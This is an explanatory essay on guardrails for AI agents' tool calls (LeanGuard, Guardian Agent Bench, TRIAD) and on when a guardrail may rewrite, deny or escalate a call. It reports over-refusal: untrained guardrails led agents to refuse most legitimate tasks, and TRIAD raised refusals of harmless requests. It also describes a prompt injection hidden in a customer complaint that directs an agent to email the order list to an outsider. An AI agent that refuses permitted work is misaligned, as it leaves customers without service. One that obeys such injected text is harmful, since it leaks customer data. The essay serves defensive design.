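SafeFix can only suggest replacements that a developer has written down in advance. LeanGuard, the guardrail built by Sankar and colleagues, can search for a repair and prove that the policy would allow it. Given a denied call with arguments x, the search looks for new arguments x′ in a finite set C such that

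EditOK(x, x′) and D(x′) = allow.

EditOK tests whether the edit preserves what the user wanted. D is the guardrail's ordinary decision on the edited call, with the stored data and history unchanged.

In the paper's example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70. Suppose the candidate amounts are 60, 50, 40 and 30. The search then works like this:

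1. **Denial.** The total would be 130, so LeanGuard denies the call.
2. **Candidates.** The search takes up to 32 possible edits, in order of preference. Here it starts with 60.
3. **Intent.** EditOK accepts a lower amount only if the task allows one.
4. **Proof.** The search tries to prove that the policy allows each candidate. Spending 60 would bring the total to 120 and spending 50 would bring it to 110, so both fail. Spending 40 brings it to exactly 100. Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, checks the argument and rejects any proof with a gap.
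5. **Ordinary admission.** The repaired call still has to pass LeanGuard's normal check before it runs, because another purchase may have used up the budget in the meantime.

EditOK adds a limit that soundness and transparency lack, since a well-written version would reject a refund of 1 in place of 450.

The search returns the first candidate it can prove, so the result depends on the order of the list. If 30 came before 40, the repair would be 30. The search can also miss a valid repair that isn't on the list. If the list contained only 60 and 50, the search would find no repair, even though the policy allows 40.

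#### What the search repaired

Sankar and colleagues replayed the denials from their τ²-bench experiment and ran the search on each. Changing the argument values could have fixed only 252 of the 1,613 denials. The search proved a repair for 88 of those, taking a median of 2 milliseconds per denial and at most 70.

| What the agent was trying to do | Denials | Denials with candidate edits | Repaired |
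|---|---|---|---|
| Return items to the shop | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| Request payment of a phone bill | 58 | 58 | 4 |
| Change a flight | 52 | 52 | 18 |
| Book a flight | 38 | 18 | 0 |
| Anything else | 39 | 13 | 2 |

Nearly three-quarters of the repairs redirected the refund to the order's original payment method. This edit is easy to find because the order record already lists that method. A denial reason that named the original payment method might have worked just as well. For 47 of the 252 denials, the search had no candidate edits to try.

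The search ran after the agents had finished, so no agent received a repair. The closest evidence comes from agents that found the correction themselves. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later proposed exactly the call that the search computed, and the task succeeded in 16 of them, compared with only 7 of the other 66. Delivering the repair might have helped in some of those 66 cases, but an agent that corrects its own call is probably also better at the rest of the task.

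The 2 milliseconds also exclude Lean's startup time. Compiling a file of up to 416 replayed checks took 43 to 50 seconds, almost all of it spent loading Lean and its mathematics library. A live guardrail would have to keep Lean loaded between calls.

### Who decides what the user meant?

The proof shows only that the policy allows the repaired call, so the user may still not want it. Someone has to write EditOK. In the budget example, Sankar and colleagues lower the amount only "when the task allows a smaller amount", but the policy doesn't determine whether it does. If the 70 units would pay for a calculation that produces nothing unless it finishes, spending 40 would stay within the budget but achieve nothing.

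Several of the actual repairs raise the same problem. In 18 cases, the search changed the payment for a flight from a travel certificate to a card. The airline's policy allows that, but the customer would spend money instead of using a certificate they already hold. In another case, an agent requested payment of a phone bill that wasn't yet overdue, and the search proved that the agent could request payment of the customer's overdue bill instead. This may well be what the customer needed, since the same model made that switch itself in another task with the same bills and succeeded. But it would be the wrong bill for a customer who had asked to pay the newer one early.

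A developer can safely decide in advance about edits that don't depend on the conversation. For example, "#1182" means order 1182 whoever writes it. But the developer can't know in advance whether a customer would rather have 200 today or 450 next week, because that depends on the customer.

The model has the conversation in its context, so it can usually judge an amount or choose a bill better than the guardrail can. But a prompt injection may have steered the model, so the guardrail must still check any repair the model approves.

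The customer is the best judge of what they want, but asking them about every edit would soon become tiresome. If the shop or airline used approval binding, it would have to ask about the flight payment anyway, because the customer's agreement to pay by certificate wouldn't cover a payment by card.

### Letting the model revise the call

Besides allowing or blocking a call, some guardrails can send criticism to the agent and let the model write a new call, so the guardrail doesn't have to decide what the user meant.

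#### Mistakes in ordinary tasks

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail that passes a call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback such as "Missing required parameter user_id". The 580 test scenarios come from six areas, including customer service, email and calendars. In 182 of them, the tools' answers were altered, for example by adding a prompt injection or leaving out data.

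It runs three checks on each proposed call at the same time:

- **Arguments:** do they match the tool's format and make sense in context?
- **Coverage:** has the agent skipped a tool that the task needs?
- **Relevance and cost:** is the call redundant or unrelated to the task?

If any check fails, the agent receives the combined feedback and can retry twice. If both retries fail, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who gets the full history and all the feedback.

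The guardrail raised the overall score of all six models, by 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro and up to 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. For comparison, adding safety instructions to the agent's standing prompt raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points but changed the scores of GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by less than half a point.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrail turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and caused the agent to fail 2 of the 429 it had passed without it. This is a good ratio, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrail's checks and judged the results, so the guardrail may have pushed agents towards answers that the judge happened to favour. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 56 of 60 sampled cases, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Naik and colleagues also didn't test a bare denial, so part of the gain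 could come from blocking bad calls and giving the agent another attempt.

In their record of why agents failed, 36% to 57% of failures came from leaving out a required call, depending on the model and framework, while only 5% to 17% came from wrong or missing arguments. A guardrail can't supply a missing call by rewriting the arguments of another, but it can request the missing call through criticism. Different argument values could fix 16% of LeanGuard's denials, which is close to the top of the 5% to 17% range, although the two studies counted different things.

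#### Tasks that contain an attack

An attack is a different reason to revise a call, because the user's task may be fine even though the agent's next call isn't. Suppose a customer's complaint contains hidden instructions to email the shop's order list to an outsider. Refusing the whole task would protect the list but leave the complaint unanswered.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* describes TRIAD, a framework in which a guardrail model chooses between "proceed", "update" and "refuse". With the complaint, it would work like this:

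1. The agent plans to email the order list and writes the call.
2. The guardrail model compares the call with the customer's request, finds that the instruction came from text the agent read, and returns "update" with an explanation.
3. TRIAD adds the explanation to the agent's context for this step, and the agent plans a refund instead.
4. The guardrail model checks the revised call. If it returns "proceed", the tool runs.

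The agent has up to three attempts, after which the run ends. "Refuse" is for requests that are harmful in themselves.

The researchers trained a small guardrail model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make this choice, using records of agents at work together with explanations and decisions written by GPT-5.4. They discarded any explanation whose decision contradicted what the agent had done. For example, if an agent had followed an injected instruction during a legitimate task, the correct label was "update".

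The main test paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacks. The table gives the results for one agent, Qwen3-32B, with the attack hidden in a tool's output. ToolSafe, an earlier guardrail, rates each call and, if it finds a risk, gives the agent only a general hint to try something safer.

| Guardrail | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
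| ToolSafe | 10.2% | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| TRIAD with ToolSafe's model | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| TRIAD with Qwen3.5-9B before training | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| TRIAD with Qwen3.5-9B after training | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

Every guardrail stopped most attacks, but only the trained one let the agent finish most of the tasks. The untrained model could make the same three decisions, but it led the agent to refuse almost everything. A guardrail therefore needs both the option to revise a call and the ability to identify when revision is appropriate. Across four agents, the trained version cut successful attacks of this kind from 69.0% to 7.8% and raised completed tasks from 41.5% to 72.7%.

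TRIAD has drawbacks too. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, Qwen3-32B refused 17% of the harmless ones with TRIAD and 1% without it. The trained guardrail also let slightly more attacks through than its untrained version. And each step took 6.98 seconds on average instead of 1.88, because a model reviewed every call, including those that needed no revision.

Revision usually ended quickly. Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93.4% led to acceptance or refusal after one more attempt, and 2.5% reached the limit. The 93.4% includes refusals, which leave the user's task incomplete.

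### The case for rewriting

Rewriting a call is much faster than sending it back. LeanGuard's search takes about 2 milliseconds, while Qwen3-32B took almost 2 seconds to plan a step even without a guardrail. A customer waiting for one refund would hardly notice the delay, but sending back 100 calls during a long job would add about three minutes, and the operator would also pay for 100 extra model calls.

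The quality of the model matters more than the delay. In the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, the two smallest models accounted for 179 of the 252 denials that different arguments could fix, and 53 of the 88 repairs. The largest model had six such denials, and the search repaired none of them. A company that runs a very small model on a phone or a till may reasonably prefer a computed correction to a conversation the model handles badly.

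But a model that ignores the reason for a denial, as the smallest Qwen model seemed to, may also ignore the note that discloses a rewrite. If a rewrite of such a model's call affects the customer, ordinary code rather than the model should send the customer the true amount.

Open correction fails most clearly when a call needs a secret that the model isn't allowed to see, such as a payment key. The corrected call would contain the key, so the guardrail can't propose it to the model, and denying the call doesn't work either.

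### The case for never rewriting

If a guardrail can only allow or deny, any call that runs is always the one the model wrote. Reviewers approve that same call, the log records it, and the model describes it correctly afterwards. Developers don't have to choose the order in which several rewriters run, or find out whether a framework merges changed arguments into the original ones or replaces the originals entirely. An attacker who takes over such a guardrail can stop a refund but can't send it to a different card.

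Following the rule also forgoes little benefit. Even if every LeanGuard repair had reached an agent and suited the customer, the repairs would have resolved 88 of 1,613 denials, about 5%.

Most harmless rewrites could happen outside the guardrail. The refund tool can accept both "#1182" and 1182. The payment service can hold its own key. An administrator can confine the whole agent to a test machine, so that no guardrail has to edit paths one at a time.

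This partly moves the rewriting into the tool, since a tool that removes the "#" also changes the argument. The tool is still the better place for such a change, because its developer knows what each argument means and the same conversion applies to every program that calls the tool. But a refund tool that quietly paid 200 when asked for 450 would still mislead the model, just as a silent rewrite by a guardrail does.

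A ban on rewriting is therefore a good default for edits that affect the user. For an edit like removing a stray "#", the ban mostly determines which file the code goes in. Some teams can't change the tools they use, so they need a way to tell which edits are safe to make in the guardrail.

### Four questions for each edit

1. Does the edit change what the user gets?
2. Can someone undo the action?
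3. Does the model need to know about the edit?
4. Can the model fix the call itself?

The questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, but most of them lead to the same few decisions. If an edit changes what the user gets, the model always needs to know, because its account of the call would otherwise be false. If the model can also fix the call, the guardrail has no reason to do it, whether or not someone could undo the action. That leaves five cases:

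| Changes what the user gets? | Can someone undo it? | Does the model need to know? | Can the model fix it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | either | No | either | rewrite and log the change |
| No | either | Yes | either | rewrite and tell the model |
| Yes | either | Yes | Yes | deny, with the reason |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | rewrite, and tell the model and the user |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | don't run it; ask a person |

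The fourth row should rarely apply. Suppose a small model keeps trying to book a meeting room for two hours when the limit is one. After two failed attempts, the guardrail could book one hour and tell both the model and the user about the change. The user can then cancel the booking or choose another room.

A guardrail often can't determine with certainty whether an edit changes what the user gets. The redactor that mistook a part number for a social security number would have classified its edit as making no difference, but the supplier received a useless order. When the guardrail can't tell, it is safer to assume that the edit does change what the user gets, especially if the call sends an email or a payment that nobody can undo.

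Applied to the shop's calls, the table gives different answers for edits that look alike:

| Edit | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Change order "#1182" to 1182 | rewrite and log | both forms name the same order |
| Change amount "1.500" to 1500 | deny, and ask which amount the agent means | the text could also mean one and a half |
| Replace the name of a payment key with the key | rewrite, and log it without the key | the model can't supply it, and a standing instruction can explain the replacement |
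| Remove a card number from an email to the courier | rewrite and tell the model | the collection goes ahead, but the customer may ask what the shop sent |
| Remove a card number from a call to the payment tool | deny, with the reason | the payment can't work without a card, and the model can choose a stored one |
| Move a deletion from the live database to a test copy | deny, and suggest the test copy | the live orders would remain, and the test copy may matter to someone |
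| Lower a refund from 450 to 200 | deny, with the limit and the approval route | the customer would get less, and the model can offer both options |

The same code for redacting card numbers is harmless in one tool but breaks the other, so a company can't approve "redaction" as a whole.

When the guardrail denies the refund, it can include a ready-made correction, but it should then offer both refund(order 1182, amount 200) and request_approval(order 1182, amount 450). If it offered only the smaller refund, the model might send it without asking the customer, who would lose the choice the denial was meant to protect.

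The answer changes if the agent's model can't use the reason the guardrail gives. Suppose the agent proposes 450 again after two explanations. The model evidently can't fix the call, and the shop can't easily recover the 200 once it has paid it. Under the last row of the decision table, the guardrail should pass the claim to a member of staff, who can approve the full 450 or ask the customer what they would accept.
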